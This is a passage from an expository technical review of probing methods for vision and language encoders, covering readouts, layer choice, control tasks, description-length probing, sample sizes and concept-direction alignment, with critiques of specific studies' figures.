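The results are much weaker. The foveated readout answered both questions correctly for 17.0% of pairs, compared with about 4% for the global readouts and 2.3% for a probe that received only the question. The oracle reached only 33.0%. Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute much of the oracle's low score to noisy outlines and colour labels. Requiring two correct answers also lowers the score, since a probe with an independent 57% chance of answering each question correctly would get both right about 33% of the time.

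The oracle's 33.0% may not measure what the patch tokens contain. The main text says the oracle averages the tokens inside the target's box, but the appendix says its input is the box cut out of the photograph and enlarged to full size. If the appendix is right, the encoder processes a new and much more detailed picture of the object, so the score is not an upper limit for tokens from the original photograph.

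Apart from averaging, the global readouts were also at a disadvantage because their probes receive the image vector z and the question vector t side by side. A linear probe's score for a colour is then w·z + u·t + b, so changing the question changes the score by the same amount for every photograph. As in the XOR problem, the probe can't use the question to choose between two animals, even if z holds the colour and position of both. An MLP can in principle combine the two vectors, but it has to learn how, whereas the foveated readout multiplies question and image by design. Part of the gap between 4% and 17% may come from this difference.

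### What does a successful readout show?

A critic can object that the foveated readout solves part of the task itself. It learns to find the target, and most of the task is finding the one object with the right combination of colour and shape.

I think the objection limits the conclusion but doesn't overturn it. On the drawn images, the readout adds only one query vector of 1,152 numbers. It can succeed only if the same direction separates target patches from other patches in nearly every image, and that separation is a property of the patch tokens. The oracle, which doesn't have to find anything, does even better. But neither result makes the summary vector more informative, so an image-search system that stores only summary vectors still can't distinguish a red circle among blue triangles from a blue circle among red triangles.

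The study also reports no test with an untrained encoder. Coloured shapes on a white background are easy to recognise from a few pixels, so a network with random weights might preserve enough of them in its patch tokens for the foveated readout to succeed. The results therefore show that SigLIP's patch tokens contain the information, but not that SigLIP's training made it accessible.

An oracle's score is a fair upper limit only when the location of the selected patches doesn't reveal the label. If the property were whether a circle is in the left half of the image, for example, selecting the circle's patches would require knowing which half it is in.

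### Attentive probing

The foveated readout is a minimal form of attentive probing, in which a probe learns weights for the patch tokens. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares attentive probing with ordinary linear probing on ImageNet. The paper's attentive probe uses 32 queries by default, each producing a separate weighted average.

| Encoder | Training task | Linear probe | Attentive probe |
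|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | Generating images | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| SimMIM | Filling in hidden patches | 51.5% | 65.1% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 67.7% | 75.6% |
| BYOL | Matching altered copies of a photograph | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.3% | 83.4% |
| DINOv2 | Matching copies and filling in patches | 85.2% | 85.6% |

Switching from a linear probe to an attentive one helps most for encoders whose training task concerns individual patches and doesn't require a good summary of the image. MAE is almost seven points behind BYOL with a linear probe but slightly ahead with an attentive probe. Linear-probe rankings therefore partly reflect how well the encoders' summaries suit the task.

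In *Beyond [cls]*, Przewięźlikowski, Balestriero and colleagues (2024) found a reason for MAE's weak summary. Many vision transformers have an extra token that gathers information from the patches through attention. In MAE, this token attends to the 196 patches almost evenly, much like an average readout. In encoders trained to match altered copies of an image, it becomes more selective in the deeper layers. Training on hidden patches doesn't reward a selective summary. Giving the informative patches more weight improved MAE's scores without changing the encoder.

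Poor pooling can't explain all of MAE's low scores, though. The pairwise probes for object grouping used MAE's patch tokens without averaging them and still did little better than guessing.

Some of the gain from attentive probing comes from a learned matrix that most attentive probes apply to the tokens before adding them up. For MAE, *Attention, Please!* reports 66.7% with a plain average, 72.1% with 12 queries and no matrix, and 75.1% with 12 queries and the matrix, so most of the improvement remains without the matrix. Adding the matrix to the plain average raised its score to 68.0%. A linear map followed by a linear classifier is still a linear classifier, so the matrix can't have let that probe express anything new, and the extra 1.3 points presumably come from easier training. A gap of a point or two between readouts is therefore weak evidence about the representation.

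A more flexible readout doesn't always raise the score. In the study of brain recordings, attention scored lower than a plain average in all six comparisons. The best readout also varies between encoders. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing*, learned an order in which to read the patches. This helped with MAE, while DINOv2's summary token already held most of what their probes could use. Low scores with the summary token, the average and an attentive readout are together much stronger evidence of a failure of the representation than a low score with any one of them.

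### Which layer?

All these comparisons use the last layer, where most researchers place their probes. But an encoder's last layers adapt to its training task and may lose properties that the task doesn't need. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports that its encoder's best visual embeddings are in the intermediate layers rather than at the output.

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained nearly 90,000 linear probes to find out how much the probe's location matters. They used 15 vision encoders and 18 classification datasets, and placed probes at eight points in every layer, the last being the layer's output. Each transformer layer contains an attention step and a small feedforward network, which usually expands the token to more coordinates, applies a nonlinear function and compresses it again.

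Placing the probe at the best location beat placing it at the output of the last layer by up to about 10 percentage points. For DINOv2, the gain was 0.1 points on photographs of flowers (from 99.6%) but 8.4 points on quick sketches (from 59.6%). In 64.8% of the combinations of encoder and dataset, the best location was inside the feedforward network, just after the nonlinear function. The last layer was the best depth more often than any other. Always placing the probe just after the nonlinear function in the last layer improved the score in 63.7% of combinations.

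That point usually has more coordinates than the layer's output, so the probe also has more weights, which may explain some of its advantage.

Gains were larger on datasets where probes initially did badly, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is partly because a score of 99.6% has almost no room to improve. Better evidence comes from a more controlled test, in which Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on clean photographs and tested them on versions with blur, noise and other damage. As the damage became more severe, the best layer moved earlier in the network. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026), an earlier paper from the group, goes further, calling the mismatch between an encoder's training images and the test images the primary cause of weak late layers.

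Another option is to let the probe use every layer. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026) trained an attentive probe to weight the summary token and the average patch token from each layer. Across 20 datasets, it beat a linear probe on the last layer's summary token by an average of 5.54 percentage points. The probe gave more weight to late layers for ordinary photographs and to intermediate layers for more specialised images. It still uses an average of the patches within each layer, so it can't recover a small object that the average has diluted. Ciernik and colleagues found that adding a readout that also selects patches helped on tasks with localised clues.

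When a linear probe scores high in a middle layer and low in the last, both scores are correct, because the encoder made the property linearly decodable and then made it harder to decode. Any claim that a property is missing therefore has to name the layer. Taking the best score from many layers, however, can overstate how decodable the property is. With 24 layers and eight points in each, a researcher has 192 scores to choose from, and the highest will be partly luck. Odonnat and colleagues chose their best locations by test accuracy, so they describe the gains as upper bounds. An unbiased score requires images that were not used to choose the location.

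## Does a high probe score come from the representation or from the probe?

Choosing the best of 192 scores can overstate what a representation encodes. A probe that is too flexible can also overstate it, because the probe learns the property largely by itself, from information that almost any representation would contain.

### Enough coordinates can separate anything

If three photographs sit at the corners of a triangle and each is labeled striped or plain, some straight line separates the two groups, whatever the labels. With four photographs at the corners of a square, no line can separate some labelings, as in the XOR example. In d dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labeling of d + 1 images in general position, meaning that they don't all lie in a flat slice with fewer than d dimensions.

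This is because the probe has d + 1 adjustable numbers (d weights and one offset) and must satisfy at most d + 1 equations, one per image: w·z + b = 1 for each striped image and w·z + b = −1 for each plain one. These equations have a solution for every possible labelling.

A convolutional layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels outputs 100,352 numbers. A linear probe can therefore fit 100 training images perfectly, whether their labels record the presence of stripes or were assigned at random. For a layer that outputs d numbers, a linear probe can generally fit any two-class labelling of up to d + 1 images, and half of all possible labellings of twice that many. If the layer outputs 2,048 numbers, the probe can still fit half of all labellings of 4,098 images.

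A probe can memorise the labels of individual training images, so only its scores on held-out images count. But if something recurs in both the training and test images, the probe can memorise a label for that and still score well on the held-out images.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Because the same words appear in many sentences, a probe that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on could learn from its training sentences that "dog" is usually a noun, then apply that label when it recognizes "dog" in a new sentence. The representation would need to identify the word but not encode its part of speech.

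Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. Their control task gives each distinct word one random tag and keeps it wherever the word appears. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The highest score one can expect is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. They then define

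selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its sentence. For the first of its two context-sensitive layers, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
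| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. It could therefore have reached its 97.3% on the real task by memorising the tags, though these gains don't prove that it did. Shrinking the hidden layer helped restrain the probe, but dropout (randomly switching off units during training), which was the most popular method, did not reliably help.

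Accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in their results shows that the same kind of linear probe scored 75.7% on random tags with an untrained network, 71.2% with ELMo's first layer and 65.2% with its second. The control score therefore partly reflects how easily the word can be identified from the representation, so selectivity is best read as a property of a probe and a representation together. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the same objection after finding that control accuracy drops when the language model's weights are random.

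### A random label per photograph is a different test

Photographs don't recur across training and test sets the way words do, so if an experimenter labels each photograph by coin toss, the label of a held-out photograph is independent of its contents and of every training label. No probe of any size can predict that label better than chance. The control score is therefore known in advance, and "selectivity" is just the real accuracy minus chance.

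Hewitt and Liang explicitly assigned random labels to word types, so every occurrence of a word got the same label. Some researchers instead randomize labels for each example. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) shuffles image labels in several vision tasks and takes the poor control scores as support for its probes. *To See or To Please* (2026) assigns random labels to 1,000 samples and finds chance accuracy at every layer of three vision-language models. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), also describes a control task as random labels for inputs and omits the rule that a recurring word keeps its label.

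Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, show how this can hide a more useful baseline. They studied vision-language models that generate a few internal vectors, called latents, between processing a picture and answering a question about it. They trained linear probes to predict the answer letter, A to D, from the state that produces the answer and from the latent that the model feeds back to itself. As a control, they gave each of the 191 questions a random letter and ran the same five-fold cross-validation, in which every question is held out once. They reason that an above-chance control score would come from the probe's capacity, but in this design only luck could produce such a score.

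The main problem is the baseline. The paper gives chance as 25%, but the correct answer is A for 71 of the 191 questions, so always answering A scores 37.2%. Across five versions of the model, probes on the answer state scored 48.7% to 69.1%, which beats that baseline by 11.5 to 31.9 points. Probes on the latent scored 32.5% to 41.9%, and four of the five did worse than always answering A. These results still support the main conclusion that the answer is linearly decodable where the model produces it and hardly at all from the latent. But the smallest margin, 11.5 points, is less than half of the "more than 25 points" of selectivity that the paper reports for every version.

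Zhang and colleagues also report an oddly low selectivity at the latent, below 10 points throughout. For the 41.9% probe, that would require a control score above 31.9%, but random letters should give about 25%, with a standard error of about three points.

Shuffling labels per image can't measure how much a probe memorises, but repeating it many times gives a permutation null. Repeating the whole search over layers with shuffled labels shows how high the best of 192 scores tends to be by chance. Shuffling can also expose a bug that leaks test labels into training.

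### What recurs in images?

Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. Visual words offer one way. In the Character Bin task, which presents one superpixel at a time, an experimenter could assign each visual word a random size bin and train the probe to predict it. The test photographs contain new superpixels of the same visual words, so a probe can learn the random bins and be tested on them.

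For properties of a whole photograph, the recurring unit could be the object class. Suppose a probe for stripes is trained on 100 classes, such as zebras, tigers and fridges, most of which are nearly always striped or nearly always plain. The control task gives each class a random label by coin toss. If 900 of 1,000 test photographs come from classes that also occur in training, a probe that has memorised the label of every training class gets those 900 right and about half of the other 100, so it scores about 95%.

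A linear probe could well get close to that. If an encoder places each class in its own tight cluster, each class behaves like a single point, and a linear probe can fit any labelling of 100 points in 2,048 dimensions. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were relatively selective partly because the text contained far more distinct words than ELMo's vectors have dimensions. With a good image encoder and a few hundred classes, a linear probe may be able to memorise the labels, contrary to the usual advice.

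The better remedy is to put different classes in the training and test sets. Memorising that zebras are striped does not help a probe detect stripes on the deckchairs and tabby cats in a test set. Conneau and colleagues likewise used different main-verb forms in their training and test sets.

If separate classes are impractical, the experimenter can shuffle the real labels within each class. This keeps the share of striped photographs in each class but breaks any other link between labels and photographs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to language models' intermediate states, whose labels depend on their position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives every position a random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. On average, the probes' AUC was higher with the real labels than with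 the labels shuffled within positions, by 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, so the probes decoded more than position. The same comparison for stripes would show whether the probe decodes anything beyond the class.

### Untrained encoders and raw pixels

A probe that passes these controls may still score well because the information was already easy to get from the image. A simple check is to train the same probe on features from an encoder with the same architecture but random weights.

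Probes can score well even on untrained encoders. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) probed untrained versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50. Colour was perfectly decodable from both. On images with 23 possible shapes and 23 possible textures, where chance accuracy is 4.3%, probes decoded each property with over 60% accuracy from the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNet and about 25% from untrained ResNet-50. Random filters still respond differently to different colours and edges, and a probe can learn to use those responses.

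If "encodes" means "decodable", an untrained encoder does encode colour. Comparing it with a trained encoder shows what training added, which is often what people want to know when they say an encoder has learned something. A small gain in accuracy can still hide a large change. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity rose from 20.6 to 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probes relied less on word identity once the network was trained.

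Raw pixels provide a baseline with no encoder. A probe on the 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 color image has many more weights to fit than one on a 2,048-number representation, so it may overfit. Shrinking the image to 26 × 26 pixels leaves 2,028 numbers, which makes the comparison fairer but removes fine detail. It makes sense to run both baselines.

The experimenter can also compare the probe with a classifier that uses only surface features. *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether language models have seen benchmark questions before, requires both a random-label control and a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. For photographs, that classifier might use average colour, the number of edges and the file size. If it detects stripes as well as the probe does, the experimenter has little reason to attribute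 the probe's score to the encoder.

### Measuring the effort as well as the score

Accuracy measures only how well the trained probe predicts the labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also measure how much effort it takes to reach that performance. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the representations of a set of images, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so better predictions shorten the message.

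Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so they build one together. Alice sends the first block of labels with no help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on those labels, Alice uses it to send the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total is the online codelength:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their representations).

Here t₁ is the number of images in the first block, K is the number of classes, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the probe learns the property from a few examples, the code is short, because nearly all the labels then take few bits to send.

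In this invented example, two encoders represent the same 16 photographs, each labelled striped or plain. Each probability is the one the current probe gives to the correct label of every photograph in the block.

| Block | Labels already sent | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1–2 | 0 | p = 0.50, 2 bits | p = 0.50, 2 bits |
| Images 3–4 | 2 | p = 0.71, 1 bit | p = 0.50, 2 bits |
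| Images 5–8 | 4 | p = 0.84, 1 bit | p = 0.50, 4 bits |
| Images 9–16 | 8 | p = 0.92, 1 bit | p = 0.92, 1 bit |
| Total | | 5 bits | 9 bits |

Both probes do equally well on the last block, so an ordinary held-out test would give the two encoders the same score. Sending the labels without a probe would take 16 bits. Using a probe reduces this by 11 bits for encoder A but only 7 for encoder B, because the probe needed more examples to learn to detect the stripes from B's output.

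Voita and Titov measured codelength on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large MLP. On ELMo's lowest layer, where a word has the same vector in every sentence, the probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The codelength was still shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on this layer, the random tags had the higher accuracy in eight and the shorter codelength in none.

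Codelength also separates trained encoders from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, the trained encoder reached 97.8% accuracy with a code of 192 kilobits, and the untrained one reached 95.7% with 294 kilobits. The untrained encoder's code was still much shorter than the 462 kilobits needed for the fixed word vectors, so codelength has to be compared with an untrained baseline, just as accuracy does. Codelength also depends on the kind of probe and the choice of blocks, and an easily learned correlate of the property will also give a short code.

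### Should the probe be simple or strong?

Pimentel and colleagues reject the idea behind selectivity. They see no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes the property, since a probe can only learn from what the representation contains. They also object to penalising memorisation, because remembering words is a large part of knowing a language. The best possible solver of a control task is a lookup table that returns the tag a word had in training, so choosing probes for high selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at lookup.

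Their alternative is to compare representations instead of tasks. A control function c simplifies the representation, for example by replacing each word's vector in context with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the extra information in the full representation:

gain = I(Y;Z) − I(Y;c(Z)) = H(Y|c(Z)) − H(Y|Z).

For English parts of speech, the uncertainty was 0.39 bits with fixed vectors and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. In vision, c could replace each superpixel's representation with the name of its visual word, and the gain would be the information the encoder adds to that name. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that changing the representation and changing the labels amount to the same kind of control if the control is randomised. The debate over which to use may therefore matter less than it seems.

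Hewitt and Liang's best argument for simple probes comes from a mistake their MLP probe often made. It labelled "Systems", in the company name "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural proper noun. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined a clue for "plural" with a clue for "name" in a way that the representation did not. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so the linear probe would mislead researchers more often.

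Usable information, I_V, depends on the chosen family of probes, V, so both sides can use it to state what they are measuring. For the two coloured balls in the XOR example, linear probes can't remove any of the uncertainty, so I_V is 0 bits. A family that includes suitable MLPs can remove all of it, so I_V is 1 bit. If V contains every possible function, I_V becomes ordinary mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* proves that enlarging V never increases the remaining uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues want V to be as large as possible, while defenders of simple probes want it to resemble whatever will use the representation next, which is often a linear layer.

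For most questions about images, a simple, explicitly stated probe family is the better choice. The largest family can't distinguish a good encoder from raw pixels, and it can't be searched fully in practice. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best, yet their estimated gain for Basque parts of speech was −0.06 bits, although a true gain can't be negative. The theory's error bound includes a term that grows with the complexity of the probe family V, so a stronger probe needs more data to give a reliable score.

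Small datasets can distort estimates for linear probes too. One of Zhang and colleagues' answer-state probes was 66.0% accurate, but its average cross-entropy was 1.89 bits, worse than the 1.83 bits from using the letter frequencies alone. By that measure, it extracted no usable information. The best linear probe can't do worse than the letter frequencies, because it could reproduce them by setting its weights to zero. This probe had only about 153 training questions for 2,048 coordinates, and it was presumably far too confident when it was wrong.

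The same framework can also include the baseline in the measurement. *Data Checklist* uses conditional V-information, which for a baseline B is

I_V(Z→Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, Z).

If a family of probes leaves 0.6 bits of uncertainty about stripes when given edge counts and average colour, and 0.4 bits when also given the representation, then the representation adds 0.2 bits that those probes can't get from edge counts and average colour alone.

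### How many images does a comparison need?

*On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a procedure for choosing the size of a probing dataset. The researcher runs a small pilot study, measures the difference between the two scores, and uses a theoretical error bound to find how many training examples would bring the error below half that difference. For a representation with 4,096 coordinates and an error of 0.05, the result is about 40,000 examples.

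That number is unreliable because the bound depends on how many different probes are possible, and Zhu and colleagues miscount them. Each of the 4,097 weights (counting the offset) can take 2³² values, so there are (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷ possible probes, but they count only 2³² × 4,097. With the correct count, the same bound requires about 73 million examples. At 65,536 examples, it allows an error larger than 1, which is uninformative because accuracy only ranges from 0 to 1. Real probes need far less data than such worst-case bounds require. The useful part of the study is its empirical finding that the recommended sizes gave at least an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two probes in its comparisons.

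The test behind that figure, McNemar's test, is easy to apply to images. It ignores every test image that both probes get right or both get wrong. If only probe A is right on a images and only probe B on b images, then

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Say that the probes disagree on 100 of 1,000 test images, with A right on 60 of these and B on 40. A is two points more accurate and χ² = 400/100 = 4, just enough. With 250 test images and the same proportions, χ² is 1, and the two-point lead could easily be luck. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, an experimenter would need about 1,900 test images. Many of the gaps between encoders that studies report are smaller than two points.

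More test images reduce the noise in the score, but they don't improve a badly trained probe. The number of training images also affects the direction a probe learns. *Probing the Probes* (2025) compared two ways of computing concept activation vectors for 148 concepts. The two methods produced nearly identical directions with 10 training examples, but different ones with 50. Agreement between methods on a tiny dataset is therefore weak evidence that either has found the right direction.

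## Has the probe found the intended property or something that accompanies it?

A probe can pass all these checks and still detect the wrong property. Suppose a test set has 500 photographs with a horse, 450 of them on a pasture, and 500 without a horse, 50 of them on a pasture. A probe that detects only pasture classifies 900 of the 1,000 correctly, but it misclassifies the 50 photographs of horses elsewhere and the 50 of pastures without a horse. Held-out images don't reveal the problem, because they have the same mix of horses and pastures as the training images. Shuffling the labels doesn't reveal it either, because the encoder does represent pasture.

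In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke use the term concept alignment for how well a probe's direction captures the intended property. They argue that accuracy is a poor measure of alignment, because probes for objects rely heavily on the objects' usual surroundings.

### Training a probe on its own mistakes

The researchers took 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from Broden, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The encoder was ResNet50, trained on ImageNet, and the probes were logistic regressions on one of its late layers. For each object, say horses, they did the following:

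1. Train a standard probe on 50 photographs with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without a horse, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a new probe to separate these false positives, labelled "horse", from the original 50 photographs without a horse.
4. Test both probes on 100 other photographs with a horse and 100 without.

Averaged over the 148 objects, the standard probes were 81% accurate. The false-positive probes were 74% accurate, although their training images contained no examples of the object. The two probes' directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.535 for the most similar pair of standard directions for different objects, countertop and toilet. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of the standard probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features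 that help predict the object but aren't part of what makes it that object.

The false positives fit this conclusion. Those for "building" suggest that the probe relies on sky, and those for "car" suggest that it relies on roads and buildings.

The two averages are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the similarity results from the procedure itself. The standard probe separates its training images perfectly, so it gives all 50 of the original photographs without a horse a negative score. It gives every false positive a positive score, because the researchers selected the false positives on that basis. The standard probe therefore already separates the false-positive probe's training images perfectly, and it would be surprising if the two directions were unrelated.

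This could happen even if the standard probe used no correlates. Suppose one coordinate of the representation responds only to horses, but noise sometimes pushes it above the cut-off when there is no horse. The false positives are the photographs with the most noise on that coordinate. A probe trained on them would learn to use the horse coordinate, so it would also detect real horses without relying on pastures.

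A rough calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a representation has 25 independent coordinates that vary equally, and a meaningless direction is chosen at random. If we average the representations of 50 images that score above zero along that direction and subtract the average for 50 random images, the result has a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the random direction. With 100 coordinates, the similarity is about 0.37. ResNet50's layer has far more coordinates, but they are correlated, so it's hard to say how much of the 0.62 is due to the selection. A fair baseline would repeat the procedure starting from a probe trained on random labels.

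The researchers also tried to remove the part of the standard direction that it shares with the false-positive direction:

v_cured = v_standard − (v_fp · v_standard) v_fp.

If v_standard is (0.6, 0.8) and v_fp is (1, 0), subtracting the shared part from v_standard leaves (0, 0.8). For cars, synthetic pictures of the new direction showed much less road and vegetation. But if the shared part includes some of the concept itself, as in the example with the noisy horse coordinate, the subtraction removes that too.

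### Where does the probe respond?

The easiest way to find out what a probe detects is to look at the images that match its direction most closely. For the standard car probe, these were street scenes with roads and buildings as well as cars. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues ranked only photographs that contained a car, so this check could not show whether an empty road would score just as high.

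They also introduce a concept localization map, which shows how much each part of an image adds to the probe's score. The layer outputs a grid of H × W positions with several channels at each position, and the probe has a weight for every channel at every position. The map's value at one position is

φ* = b/(HW) + Σ_c v_c z_c,

where z_c is the value of channel c at that position, v_c is its weight and b is the probe's constant offset. Every position gets an equal share of b, so the values add up to the probe's total score. Here is an invented photograph with a 2 × 2 grid and b = −1.2:

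| Position | Content | Σ_c v_c z_c | φ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | Sky | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Top right | Trees | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Bottom left | Car | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Bottom right | Road | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | | 4.4 | 3.2 |

The total is positive, so the probe correctly answers "car", but the road contributes three times as much as the car does.

On real photographs, the standard car probes often responded to the lower parts of cars, including the wheels, and to the road. Building probes often responded to the upper corners of the image. The researchers suspect that these probes respond to sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors, but that doesn't explain why they respond only to the corners and not to the whole sky. Convolutional networks add padding around an image, and the researchers suggest that this lets ResNet50 encode position near the edges.

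The maps can suggest which pixels are responsible for the score, but they don't prove it. In a late layer, each position combines information from a large part of the image, so a bright corner may reflect something elsewhere. A simple follow-up would be to cover the corners and check whether the score drops.

### Can synthetic pictures be trusted?

Activation maximisation creates an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase the cosine similarity between the image's representation and the probe's direction. Small random rotations, crops and changes of scale between steps discourage fine noise patterns that people can't interpret. For the standard probes in *Probing the Probes*, this produced images of boats with water, cars with roads, and horses with grass or hay.

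People may not learn much from such pictures, even though they look informative. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this on single channels of the classifier InceptionV1. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch covering a different place, and had to choose the copy that activated the channel more. Some participants could first study nine synthetic pictures for the channel. Others got ordinary photographs that activated it strongly, or no reference images.

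Participants shown synthetic pictures chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those shown no reference images. Those shown photographs or other kinds of reference image scored 66% to 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63%. The synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than photographs. In an earlier experiment with a different task, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) found that photographs helped more than synthetic pictures.

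A more basic worry is that the network may process synthetic pictures differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a network's owner can exploit such a difference. They added a small circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic picture and switches a unit's behaviour accordingly. A unit altered this way could respond to feathers in photographs while its synthetic picture showed a doughnut. Altering every unit in InceptionV1's last layer this way reduced ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

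The problem can also arise in a network that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues made synthetic pictures for the classes of an ordinary InceptionV1 and compared their activations with those of photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic picture resembled those for photographs of its own class only about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose in the last third. This is somewhat reassuring for probes on late layers, but the network could still produce similar activations there in different ways.

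They also prove that knowing where a function has its maximum is not enough to predict its other values without already knowing a lot about the function. The same limit applies to probes. Suppose two car probes both give their highest score to a picture of a car on a road. The first might give 0.9 to a car without a road and 0.1 to a road without a car, and the second might do the reverse. Activation maximisation could produce the same picture for both, even though only the first detects cars.

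Geirhos and colleagues recommend using these pictures to explore a network but not to confirm what it does. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend that researchers also use them to verify probes. The more cautious advice seems right. A road in the synthetic picture is a good reason to test the probe on photographs of empty roads, but the conclusion about the probe should rest on the result of that test.

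Newer methods produce much clearer pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) takes real reference images, such as photographs from a class, and adjusts the synthetic picture until each channel has a spread of activations similar to that of the reference images, rather than making the activation as high as possible. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the right class, compared with 21.3% for the standard method and 29.4% for MACO, a more recent one. The 58 participants in a study also found VITAL's pictures easier to interpret.

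A clearer picture isn't necessarily better for finding correlates. If the reference photographs show cars on roads, matching their activations may put a road in the picture even if the probe doesn't respond to roads. Görgün and colleagues reduce this risk by giving more weight to activations that matter more to the unit or direction in question. The picture then also depends on how well the weights measure relevance.

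### Changing an image until the probe responds

Concept backpropagation starts from a real input instead of noise. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Concept backpropagation*, search for a small change s* to an input s that brings the probe's output to a chosen value o. They minimise

λ₁ |P(L(s ⊙ s*)) − o| + λ₂ dist(s, s*),

where L is the network up to the probed layer, P is the probe, ⊙ applies the change to the input, and dist measures how different the result is from the original. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between satisfying the probe and preserving the input.

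If changing a photograph to raise a car probe's output adds a road instead of making the photograph more car-like, that is a sign that the probe is misaligned with the intended property. Hammersborg and Strümke's clearest example uses a table of housing data. They probed a small network for the ratio of bedrooms to occupants. Raising the probe's output also raised the average number of rooms in several cases, although that number isn't part of the ratio. The probe's score alone would not have shown that the network represents the two together.

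Images are harder because the search can get the desired probe output by adding faint noise across the picture. The researchers therefore used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They changed the code instead of the pixels. With handwritten digits, they maximised "loopiness", the property that 0, 6, 8 and 9 share. The search succeeded, but the new digits often looked very different from the originals.

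The autoencoder can also add correlates of its own. If it was trained on photographs in which cars are always on roads, it may be unable to draw a car anywhere else. The results changed greatly with the balance between λ₁ and λ₂, so one altered image is weak evidence about what the probe detects.

### Other ways to find the direction

If standard probes pick up the surroundings, a different way of computing a concept's direction might help. The usual concept activation vector (CAV) comes from a classifier's weights. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (*Navigating Neural Space*, 2022) point out that the weights that best detect a concept may not point in the direction in which the concept changes the representation.

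Suppose a representation has two numbers. The first is the amount of stripes plus the image's brightness, and the second is the brightness alone. To detect stripes, a classifier subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights point along (1, −1). But adding stripes to an image changes only the first number, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.71, even though the classifier uses no correlate of stripes and makes no mistakes.

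A pattern CAV avoids this by taking the difference between two averages:

v_pattern = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average representation of images with the concept and μ⁻ that of images without it. In the example, brightness is the same on average in both groups, so it cancels out and leaves (1, 0).

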